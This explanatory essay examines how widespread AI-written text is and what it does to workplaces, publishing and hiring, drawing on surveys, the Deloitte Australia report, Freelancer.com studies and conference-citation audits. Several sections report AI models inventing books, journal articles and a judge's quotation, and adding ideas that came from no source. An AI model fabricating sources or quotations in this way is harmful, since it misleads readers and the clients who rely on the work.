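In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2025), Sun and colleagues estimated that the AI-written share of posts rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium and 39% on Quora between January 2022 and October 2024, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. Medium and Quora carry essays and explanatory answers, the sort of text a chatbot writes on request, while much of Reddit is conversation. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, estimated that 54% of LinkedIn posts longer than 100 words were probably AI-written in October 2024.

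The same company judged that 82% of 558 herbal remedy books released on Amazon between January and September 2025 were probably AI-written. It sells AI detectors, so it benefits from alarming results, and it can choose where to look for them. Cheap guides to herbal remedies are also easy to produce quickly, so the figure can't be generalized to self-published novels or memoirs.

### Generated, edited or corrected

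A model can write a whole text from a short request, rewrite a person's draft, or correct its spelling and grammar. Readers might object to the first and welcome the last, but both count as "AI use". In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) argue that people typically use models to improve their own writing rather than to produce whole passages. The prompts they collected from colleagues and students included requests to polish a text or refine its grammar. Similarly, in a survey of 5,229 researchers for the journal Nature, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft.

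Estimates of how many web pages are AI-written can differ by a factor of 30, depending on whether they include pages that are only partly AI-written. The search-marketing firm Ahrefs reported that 74.2% of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 contained AI text. Its detector judged only 2.5% of the pages to be entirely AI-written, and most to be a mix of human and AI writing.

| Texts | Narrow count | Broad count |
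|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 5.2% AI-generated | 9.1% AI-generated or mixed |
| New web pages, April 2025 | 2.5% entirely AI-written | 74.2% with some AI text |
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | 40% of passages | 89% of papers |

In the last row, the narrow count comes from 255-word passages that Holzwarth and colleagues picked at random from the papers. It may be too low, because a short passage is less likely to contain one of the words that models overuse. Still, it shows that "89% of papers" does not mean that AI wrote 89% of the text. AI use was also uneven within papers. Signs of it appeared in 68% of such passages from discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and in 32% of those from methods sections.

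Countries differ for a similar reason. For all of 2025, the estimate was 72% for papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and 37% for the others. Many authors in the first group probably use a model to put their own findings into better English. But native speakers may also be better at spotting and removing a model's typical words, as Kobak and colleagues point out, so part of the gap could come from the method missing more of their AI use.

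All three methods are likely to miss text that AI has only corrected, because fixing a comma or a verb ending adds few of the words and patterns they detect. Surveys are the only way to count it, and people may under-report their use of AI.

### A speech that nobody had checked

These estimates don't show whether the sender read the text before passing it on, though occasionally the text itself does. On 9 June 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature in Canada, gave a speech that included remarks a chatbot had addressed to its user. *Canadian MLA uses AI very unintelligently, goes viral* (Ali, 2026) reports that Oliver finished a sentence about the powers of certain offices and then read out a line beginning "Here's a more", the kind of phrase a chatbot uses to introduce a new draft.

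Accounts differ on the number of such passages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* mentions two, and Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* (2026) mentions three. The video spread widely in late July, about seven weeks after the speech. Oliver later confirmed using AI to prepare the speech, according to CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026).

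Leftovers like these are much stronger evidence than style. A person might write "delve" or three neat examples in a row, but nobody drafting their own speech introduces the next paragraph as a more natural version of the last. Oliver can't have checked the text carefully and still left those lines in. But a speech without such lines may be just as unchecked, since deleting one line would have removed the evidence. These cases show that some people pass on text they haven't read, but not how many.

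### How Wikipedia and others have responded

In August 2025, editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a "speedy deletion" rule for articles that show clear signs that an AI wrote them and no person reviewed them. An administrator can remove such an article at once, without the usual week of discussion. The signs include remarks addressed to the AI's user, such as an offer to expand the article, references that could not be real, such as a book with an invalid ISBN, and citations to real sources that have nothing to do with the subject.

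The rule is more reliable than judging by style because an administrator can look up a book number and get a definite answer. But it catches only careless users. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and repairs the references can still publish an article whose claims don't match its sources, and an editor has to read those sources to find out.

In March 2026, the English-language Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing if they review each change and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules that require them to check the result. The policy warns that a model asked for light corrections may also change a sentence's meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support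 it.

The ban therefore distinguishes between generating, rewriting and correcting text, which most prevalence estimates don't do. It also relies heavily on editors' honesty, because a reader of the finished article usually can't tell which of these a model did. Under the policy, style alone is not enough to justify punishing an editor, since some people naturally write like a chatbot.

Russell and colleagues sampled 200 newspapers to study disclosure of AI use. Two had banned AI-generated content, 12 allowed AI under published rules, and the researchers found no public policy at the other 186.

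Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who use its self-publishing service to tell the company about AI-generated content. It counts text as AI-generated if a model wrote it, even if the author then edited it heavily. Authors who wrote the text themselves and used AI only to refine or correct it do not have to disclose that. Amazon does not show these disclosures to shoppers.

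## What does polished but empty text do at work?

Polished but empty text usually saves its sender time but takes up its readers' time. In a 2025 survey, 40% of American desk workers said a colleague had sent them such text in the past month. The survey's sponsor estimates that it costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year, but participants thought most of the time counted in that estimate would have been spent on the same work without AI. Experiments show that AI makes writing quicker, but they rarely measure how long readers need to check and fix the result.

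### The workslop survey

In August and September 2025, the research arm of BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab ran an online survey of 1,150 self-described full-time desk workers in the United States. The researchers coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work content that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

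According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, participants saw a description of workslop, not the word. Collins (2025) quotes the question in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* It covered work that participants believed was AI-generated and that looked complete, but was unhelpful or low quality, or seemed to have taken the sender too little effort. The question is broader than the definition of workslop, because a useful document can also look as if it took little effort.

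In the past month, 40% of participants had received workslop, and on average they judged 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop. They said each case took them 1 hour and 56 minutes. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports that 54% of managers had received it, compared with 38.5% of non-managers. It mostly passed between peers, but bosses sent it too. One project manager, quoted in MacLellan's (2025) *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, 'workslop' is a giant time suck*, redid a poor piece of work because asking a supervisor to redo it felt uncomfortable.

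According to Axios, 18% of participants who used AI at work said they had passed on AI output that was poor, careless or unhelpful. BetterUp reports that 53% of employees admitted sending workslop. The higher figure probably includes anyone who conceded that even a little of their work might qualify.

Many recipients of workslop thought worse of the senders. About half saw them as less creative (54%), less capable (50%) and less reliable (49%), while 42% saw them as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. Nearly a third were less willing to work with them again. Collins points out that about 10% said workslop had raised their opinion of a colleague, and takes this as a sign that some people answered carelessly.

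Part of the disapproval may be a reaction to AI itself. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the report's quality. They trusted employees who had not used AI 68% of the time, and those who had 24% of the time. The workslop survey can't separate disapproval of AI from disapproval of poor work, because its participants were thinking of work they believed was both poor and AI-generated.

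The BetterUp article cited above reports 1,004 participants and 1 hour 51 minutes per case, but a graphic in it gives 1,150 participants. The methodology note in BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* and the press coverage also give 1,150, so that is the better figure for the published survey. Fortune (2025) described the survey as ongoing that September, which suggests that 1,004 was an earlier count. The choice hardly matters, since BetterUp reports the same 40%, 15.4% and $186 with both.

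### Checking the $9 million

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month, or $2,232 a year, for each affected worker. For a company with 10,000 workers, that comes to $8.9 million a year if 40% are affected and $9.2 million if 41% are. The inputs to these totals are mostly participants' guesses.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Workers affected | 40% | Memory of the past month, plus a guess that AI did the work |
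| Time per case | 1 hour 56 minutes | Recipients' estimates |
| Value of the time | Average salary | Participants' own reports |
| Extra time compared with work done without AI | About 20 minutes | Recipients' guesses, which the $9 million ignores |

The $186 monthly cost is hard to reconstruct because BetterUp's summaries don't include the number of cases per worker. If a worker dealt with one case a month, the 1 hour 56 minutes spent on it would cost $186 only at about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year. At $40 an hour, one case would cost about $77, so $186 would mean two or three cases a month.

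The last row of the table matters most because people also have to read, question and correct work that colleagues produce without AI. Participants thought that dealing with a case of workslop took them about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves, a comparison that a BetterUp researcher repeated to AB magazine. The extra 20 minutes is 18% of the 1 hour 51 minutes spent on a case. If AI is responsible only for that share, the cost to the company falls from $8.9 million to about $1.6 million.

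That lower figure is no more reliable, since recipients had to imagine a version that nobody wrote. BetterUp calls its $9 million estimate a minimum because it excludes staff turnover and lost trust, but it also excludes any time the senders saved.

### What recipients could and couldn't notice

Collins mainly objects that the researchers asked only about bad AI work. People who send workslop might have sent something just as poor without AI, and colleagues may have sent helpful AI work that saved everyone time. The 20-minute comparison partly addresses the first point, but nothing in the survey addresses the second, so it can't show whether AI raises or lowers productivity overall.

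Participants also had to guess whether AI was involved, which most readers do badly. Someone who gets a vague memo from a colleague may wrongly blame AI, which would make workslop look more common than it is.

The survey is just as likely to have undercounted workslop, because workslop looks finished and participants could report only the cases they recognized. A manager who approved a smooth project summary that left out a missed deadline wouldn't have counted it, even if the omission caused problems for the company months later.

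BetterUp also used its summary of the survey to promote its own coaching platform, after attributing workslop to poor leadership and a lack of trust and recommending that companies develop "human capabilities". This doesn't make the survey answers false, but it is a reason to look for the same pattern in other sources.

### Why people send it

The same team continued its survey until March 2026 and reached nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted sending it. The survey period began in September 2025, so the total probably includes some of the original participants and isn't an independent check of the earlier results.

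The team names three causes of workslop. Some employers require everyone to use AI without training them, so people use it mainly to show they have complied. Others have merged jobs and cut budgets, leaving staff overloaded. Trust in employers has also fallen. In the first survey, 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why, and BetterUp associates trust within a team with 61% less workslop. All of this relies on people's reports about themselves and their colleagues, and someone who distrusts a colleague may be quicker to call their work slop.

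Independent research supports a related explanation, that colleagues see the finished document but not the work behind it. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer that Anthropic built. They used a language model to sort the answers, and two human coders who checked a sample agreed with about 84% of the model's judgements.

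Of the interview accounts that touched on how much labour had gone into a piece of work, 82% described hiding it or letting it stay hidden, and under 6% described trying not to hide it. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. People were much more careful about whether they could answer for the result. Scientists were the most careful, with nine accounts of protecting that ability for every account of giving it up. One said that AI invented quotations about half the time, and that experts would review the application it was being used for.

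The participants were describing their own habits, and they came from online platforms for paid tasks. But their answers suggest that people check AI work more thoroughly when they expect a reader who could catch a mistake. Hancock similarly told MacLellan that teams whose members criticise one another's work and keep high standards get less workslop.

By autumn 2026, some executives who had promoted AI were complaining about the results. Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, had told staff in 2025 that he expected everyone to use AI. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports his warning that unreviewed AI output was creating work for colleagues. The head of a recruiting company went further and banned AI-written internal messages, according to Tangermann. Such a ban is hard to enforce when most people can't recognise AI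 writing, and the fall in supervisors' trust gives employees a reason to hide their use of it.

### Time saved by writers, time spent by readers

Controlled studies mostly find that AI helps the person using it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave a random selection of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email and writing software. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the six-month trial. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer-service agents with AI suggestions resolved about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among newer staff. The resolution rate also reflects the effect on readers, because a problem counts as resolved only if the customer got help.

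Most evidence on longer documents doesn't include a check by someone who has to act on the text. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those given ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and graders from the same occupations rated their work 18% higher. But the graders didn't have to act on the texts, and a colleague who did might have found gaps they missed.

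In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Consultants who used GPT-4 reached the right answer 19 percentage points less often than those who worked without it, but graders rated their recommendations as better argued, even when the answer was wrong.

The experiments and the complaints can both be right, because the experiments measure writers' time and the complaints are about readers' time. Suppose a company's employees write 100 memos with AI and save half an hour on each, or 50 hours in all. If 20 of the memos are workslop and each takes one reader two hours to sort out, the readers lose 40 hours and the company is still ten hours ahead. With 30 such memos, the readers lose 60 hours and the company is ten hours behind. But if AI is responsible for only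 20 minutes of each reader's two hours, those 30 memos add only ten hours of work and the company is 40 hours ahead.

The time wasted also grows with the number of readers. A memo that saves its writer half an hour but wastes five minutes for each of ten readers causes a net loss of 20 minutes, though neither the writer nor any one reader sees the total.

Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* reports that people spend about four of every ten hours AI saves them on correcting its output, which would still leave a gain of about six hours. Workday sells business software, so this figure needs the same caution as BetterUp's. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, similarly concludes from earlier research that checking, more than writing, often limits what people get from AI.

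Furze argues in *The Effort Economy of Slop* that something is slop when it shifts effort from the writer to the reader. Revising a sentence six times spares every reader some trouble, whereas forwarding an unread AI draft leaves readers to check the facts and work out what matters. Kommers and colleagues use "asymmetric effort" to describe only the producer's side.

A useful test for slop compares the effort of reading a text with the effort its reader would have needed without it. This is better than the definition Furze adopts from social media, that slop takes more effort to consume than to produce. By that definition, an accurate set of instructions that AI wrote in ten seconds would be slop because it takes longer than that to read, even if it saved the reader an afternoon.

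People could always send careless work, but it used to take them some time to produce. Hancock, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*, sees this change as the main difference between workslop and ordinary sloppy work. Now that it takes so little time, one person can produce far more of it than colleagues have time to check.

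### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The department had commissioned the report from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 (US$290,000) because it wanted independent evidence on whether the system worked as intended.

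Emails and letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations describe some of the errors. The report attributed two nonexistent books to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and cited one of them on five pages. It also cited a law journal article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find and gave an article by Terry Carney the wrong title. Its account of a federal court case included a quotation that the judge never wrote.

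Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the media. He told the Associated Press that he noticed the problem because one of Crawford's supposed books had a title that sounded "preposterous" and was outside her field (Newsday, 2025). The Australian Financial Review broke the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

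Most readers would have had no reason to suspect these references. They named real academics, a real publisher and a real journal, and gave years, volumes and page numbers in the proper legal style. Readers who don't know the field usually take such details as a sign that someone has done the research. Rudge called the academics' work "tokens of legitimacy", cited by people who had not read it. Unlike an empty memo, a false reference is easy to expose by looking it up.

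Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance released. Just before finishing the report, its staff had used AI for two tasks that seemed to concern only presentation: shortening an existing summary of the court case, and completing and formatting the draft citations according to a style guide. The tools included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were already old. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

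Asking a model to "complete" a draft citation was risky if the citation lacked a title or a page number, because a model can fill the gap with whatever such a citation usually contains. The false books may have arisen this way. Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles, which fits Deloitte's account that its staff had real sources and the AI garbled them. Carney's article fits Rudge's account better. The journalist who contacted the department wrote that Deloitte had cited the article to support a recommendation about system design, when it argued against overly strict conditions on welfare. Deloitte's staff might have read some sources and not others.

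Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the whole report. The firm corrected the references and the account of the court case, but maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Nobody has shown that the findings were wrong, but if they did not depend on the false references, those references mainly made the report look better supported than it was. Rudge thought misquoting the judge was more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law.

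Deloitte and its client department also disagreed about disclosure. The department had approved an AI tool for analysing computer code, but had not approved using AI on the citations. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors to its client. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the client department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never attributed them to AI. Rishniw asked for the final instalment back, and Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens wanted the whole fee returned. In December 2025, officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

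In a later, similar case, Deloitte Canada admitted that AI had produced false citations in a $1.6 million report on health workers for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Companies bidding for the province's contracts must now declare whether they intend to use AI, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

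Australia plans a similar rule for consultants. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Trust* commits the government to requiring them to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work, and to making clear in contracts that they remain fully responsible for the result. But such a declaration would not have covered Deloitte's errors, which came from an unplanned use of AI at the end of the job.

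## What happens when good prose no longer shows effort or ability?

Readers could once infer something about a writer's effort or ability from good prose, because it was hard to produce. AI has made it easy. On one large freelancing site, the link between a well-tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer weakened by about half after the site introduced an AI letter writer. Some readers now rely more on track records and recommendations. Others refuse to read anything that looks AI-written, which also penalises people whose own writing looks that way.

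### Why a good letter was once informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how even a useless act can signal a hidden quality if the act is harder for people who lack that quality. His main example was education, but a cover letter works the same way.

Suppose an employer can't see how able the applicants are, and a good letter brings its sender a benefit worth 10. Writing one takes time and effort worth 4 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one, who needs more drafts and more help. The able applicant gains 6 by writing the letter, while the other would lose 2 and doesn't write one. The employer can therefore infer that whoever sent a good letter is able, even if its content is uninformative.

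This works only while the reward lies between the two costs. If AI cuts both costs to 1, everyone sends a good letter and the employer learns nothing from it. The reward also falls. If half the applicants are able, and the employer values an able one at 10 and a less able one at nothing, an applicant with a good letter is worth 5 on average. After subtracting the letter's cost, able applicants gain 4 instead of 6, and the others gain 4 instead of nothing. Applicants still can't safely stop sending letters, because employers would assume that anyone who did was less able. Knowledge at Wharton describes this change on the freelancing site, where a tailored letter became a prerequisite instead of a way to stand out.

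Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows with a theoretical model that when AI makes writing easier, able people may still stand out by producing more. Suppose AI cuts the effort of writing a letter to 1 unit for able applicants and 1.25 for the others. An application eight times as demanding would take the less able 10 units, as much as they could gain from it, so they would have no reason to attempt it. It would take the able 8 units, twice the effort they spent before AI. Able applicants could also offer evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, if the employer has time to run one.

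### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested these ideas on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post. Proposals nearly identical to others by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The site's click records also showed how long most applicants took between opening a job post and applying.

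Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Workers wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and those who spent longer were also more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $150.

By spring and summer 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Proposals from the site's own AI tool scored lower when they had taken longer, the reverse of the old pattern. Better proposals no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well, but employers still paid something for them, so they may not have fully adjusted.

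To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to model the market, then removed written proposals from the model. Employers in this simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a proposal to justify the price they lost jobs to cheaper rivals. LeadDev reported the fall in wages as if it had already happened, but it comes from simulating an extreme case in which employers learn nothing from proposals.

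*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied what happened on the same site when it launched its AI tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with the rest. They measured how closely a letter was tailored to the job post by counting the distinctive words the two shared.

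Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (here, private messages from employers) fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. Experienced employers changed their behaviour more than inexperienced ones. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%.

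Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the number of jobs filled or the number completed. These results do not refute Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because workers used the tool for only about 17% of letters and the data end five months after its launch. Totals can also stay the same while different people get the work. But if employers had been choosing much worse workers, the share of jobs completed should probably have fallen, so the harm in those first months was probably small.

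### Does AI help strong or weak applicants more?

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make a signal more or less informative, depending on whose writing it improves more. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 8 and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's score and 4 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and a reader can hardly tell the pitches apart. If it adds 3 points to the expert's score and 1 to the novice's, the scores become 11 and 5, and the difference is clearer than before.

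In one experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. The 801 evaluators, who had experience hiring or investing in those fields, guessed whether each writer had relevant experience. They knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. It also made them 6% to 9% more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. But evaluators judged the expertise of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers used ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that experts in this group knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to guide the chatbot, while novices didn't. The experiment took place in 2023, and newer models may need less guidance.

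Better application letters don't always bring more interviews. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write an application letter to one of four companies, including Philips and PwC. Half could use ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version at the time. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, marked the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants improved most.

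But the recruiters were no more likely to invite these students to interviews. The recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither. It improved introductions and conclusions but not the passages explaining why students wanted the job, even though students repeatedly asked for help with those passages. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

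| Study | Effect on the writing | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Galdin and Silbert | Average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18 | Value of a better proposal fell from $25.67 to $14.85 |
| Cui and colleagues | Tailoring rose by 0.16 SD with access to the tool | Correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Higher-quality pitches, more alike | Errors about expertise rose by 4–9% |
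| Abbas Nejad and colleagues | Letters improved by 0.2 SD | No more invitations to interview |

### Complex writing in scientific papers

Scientists may have lost a similar shortcut. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 (papers posted online before a journal accepts them). They used the words in the abstracts to estimate which ones AI had helped write. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality.

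Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. In science, complex wording may accompany technical detail and careful qualification, even though most readers prefer plainer prose. Among papers with signs of AI, the more complex ones were less likely to be published. The AI-assisted papers were also more complex on average. The pattern held in all three collections of preprints the researchers studied, and again in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

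Signalling theory alone predicts that the relationship would disappear, not reverse. Perhaps authors with weak results rely more on AI, and heavier use makes the prose more complex. Reviewers may also have recognised AI prose and marked it down, whatever the quality of the research. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations. Publication is also a poor measure of quality for papers posted shortly before the study ended, because many good ones would still have been under review. The conference scores don't have this problem.

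The number of papers is rising too. After authors first showed signs of using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the collection of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues could not show that AI caused the increase, since people may adopt it when they already have more to write. Either way, reviewers have more to read and can't use the quality of the prose to sort it.

### Invented references in accepted papers

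A reference list is another sign of effort that AI can now easily produce. Listing 40 relevant works once meant at least finding them, but a chatbot can make up a plausible list. It is easy to check whether a cited paper exists, so invented references show whether expert readers look beyond appearances.

GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It confirmed 100 such references in 51 papers, about 1% of the total. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) and other later accounts give 53 papers. At least three reviewers had read each of the affected papers. According to Fortune (2026), some of the references combined details from several real papers, while others had an author, title or journal that didn't exist.

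Other conferences have had the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked everything published at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 papers that cited at least one non-existent work. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they checked. At a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three such references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers. In one of its examples, the title and venue were real but every author was wrong. The supposed authors were all well-known researchers in the field, so their names would have reassured a reviewer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which covers 2.5 million papers in four large collections, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025.

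These counts can't show how often reviewers catch invented references, because they leave out papers that reviewers rejected. The organisers of ACL 2026, another language technology conference, say that reviewers found many such references. Software then flagged over 100 papers that had already been accepted, and senior reviewers confirmed that the references did not exist. The conference rejected all of these papers.

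Reviewers may also check a paper's methods carefully and skip its references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. At a minute each, looking up 50 references would take almost an hour, on top of the time needed to judge the research. In the same survey, 87% of researchers said they always verified references from AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, but it does not prove that the paper's results are wrong.

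### When writers admit using AI

Readers who know that AI helped write something usually trust the writer less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, published in 2025. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, participants saw people who disclosed their use of AI as less legitimate and so trusted them less, even when they already suspected AI use. Zhu and Molnar found a similar penalty in their email experiment.

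Readers don't always penalize disclosed AI use. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which labels on news-like posts had no significant effect on how credible people found them. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had another 401 recruiters rate some of the students' letters. Some recruiters knew which letters had involved ChatGPT, while others knew only that some had. On average, this information didn't change their ratings, and disclosing AI use didn't hurt the students who had used it. But when recruiters knew that a student had written a strong letter without AI, they rated it higher and were more likely to offer an interview.

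Unlabelled AI use may not affect readers' trust. In a study by Joos and colleagues, participants could seldom recognise AI-edited LinkedIn posts and trusted them as much as the originals. They gave the highest ratings to posts to which the model had added an idea that came from neither the author nor any source. The study used only six original posts, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Writers therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI. In the article for Katie Couric Media, Molnar points out that people who use it secretly get the benefits with little risk, while those who are open about it damage their reputations. A disclosure rule would mostly penalise the people who obey it, unless someone could check who had used AI.

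### Readers who refuse to read

Some readers now stop reading when they suspect a text was written by AI. *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) traces the phrase "ai;dr", modelled on "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read), to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. The phrase spread in February 2026, after a developer applied it to a researcher's long letter of resignation from Anthropic. Two days later, a blog post titled "ai;dr" reached the front page of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. The post argued that readers owe nothing to a text its author couldn't be bothered to write.

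This is a signalling argument, since it treats the writer's effort as a guarantee that the text is worth reading. Furze objects that readers can't see the effort. One author may feed a model their own notes, reject most of its suggestions and rewrite the rest, while another pastes in whatever the model produces, and the finished texts can look alike. Furze compares this to an experiment by Elizabeth Newton in which people tapped out well-known songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to recognise half the songs, but listeners identified three of 120.

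Effort may also be the wrong thing to value. In *The unwritten and the unread*, Sag discusses a paper in which the law professor John McGinnis argues that scholarship exists to improve public understanding of the law and that unaided labour is only a means to that end. By this standard, authors may use AI extensively if they check their claims and can stand behind them. Sag replies that effort is sometimes the point, as in a personal letter, where the time it took shows that the sender cares.

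Sag also worries that distrust could feed on itself, as in George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. Suppose a personal letter is worth 10 to its reader if someone wrote it with care and nothing if a chatbot wrote it. Writing with care takes effort worth 4, and some people would rather not write than use AI. If a fifth of letters come from chatbots, readers who can't tell them apart value each letter at 8, and careful writing is still worthwhile. Once chatbots write more than 60% of letters, the value drops below 4 and the careful writers stop, leaving only the chatbots' letters.

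So far, open suspicion of AI writing seems fairly uncommon among book buyers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026, and found clear suspicion that AI had written the book in only 4.4% of them. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is just 13 of 37 reviews. Among the seven other categories, gardening had the highest share, at 5.7%.

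The study can't show whether the suspicions were correct. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like copied ChatGPT answers. Reviewers who mentioned AI complained more about thin content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. They may have suspected AI because a book was shallow, or the book may have been shallow because AI wrote it. The average star rating could hide the problem from buyers. The most suspected book still had 4.1 stars, though half of its critical reviewers blamed AI.

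### Honest writers under suspicion

Readers who reject text that sounds like AI will also reject some that people wrote. In the detection tests, urologists suspected AI had written over a third of the published abstracts. As Furze notes, Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing warns that none of them is proof, because models learned all these habits from people.

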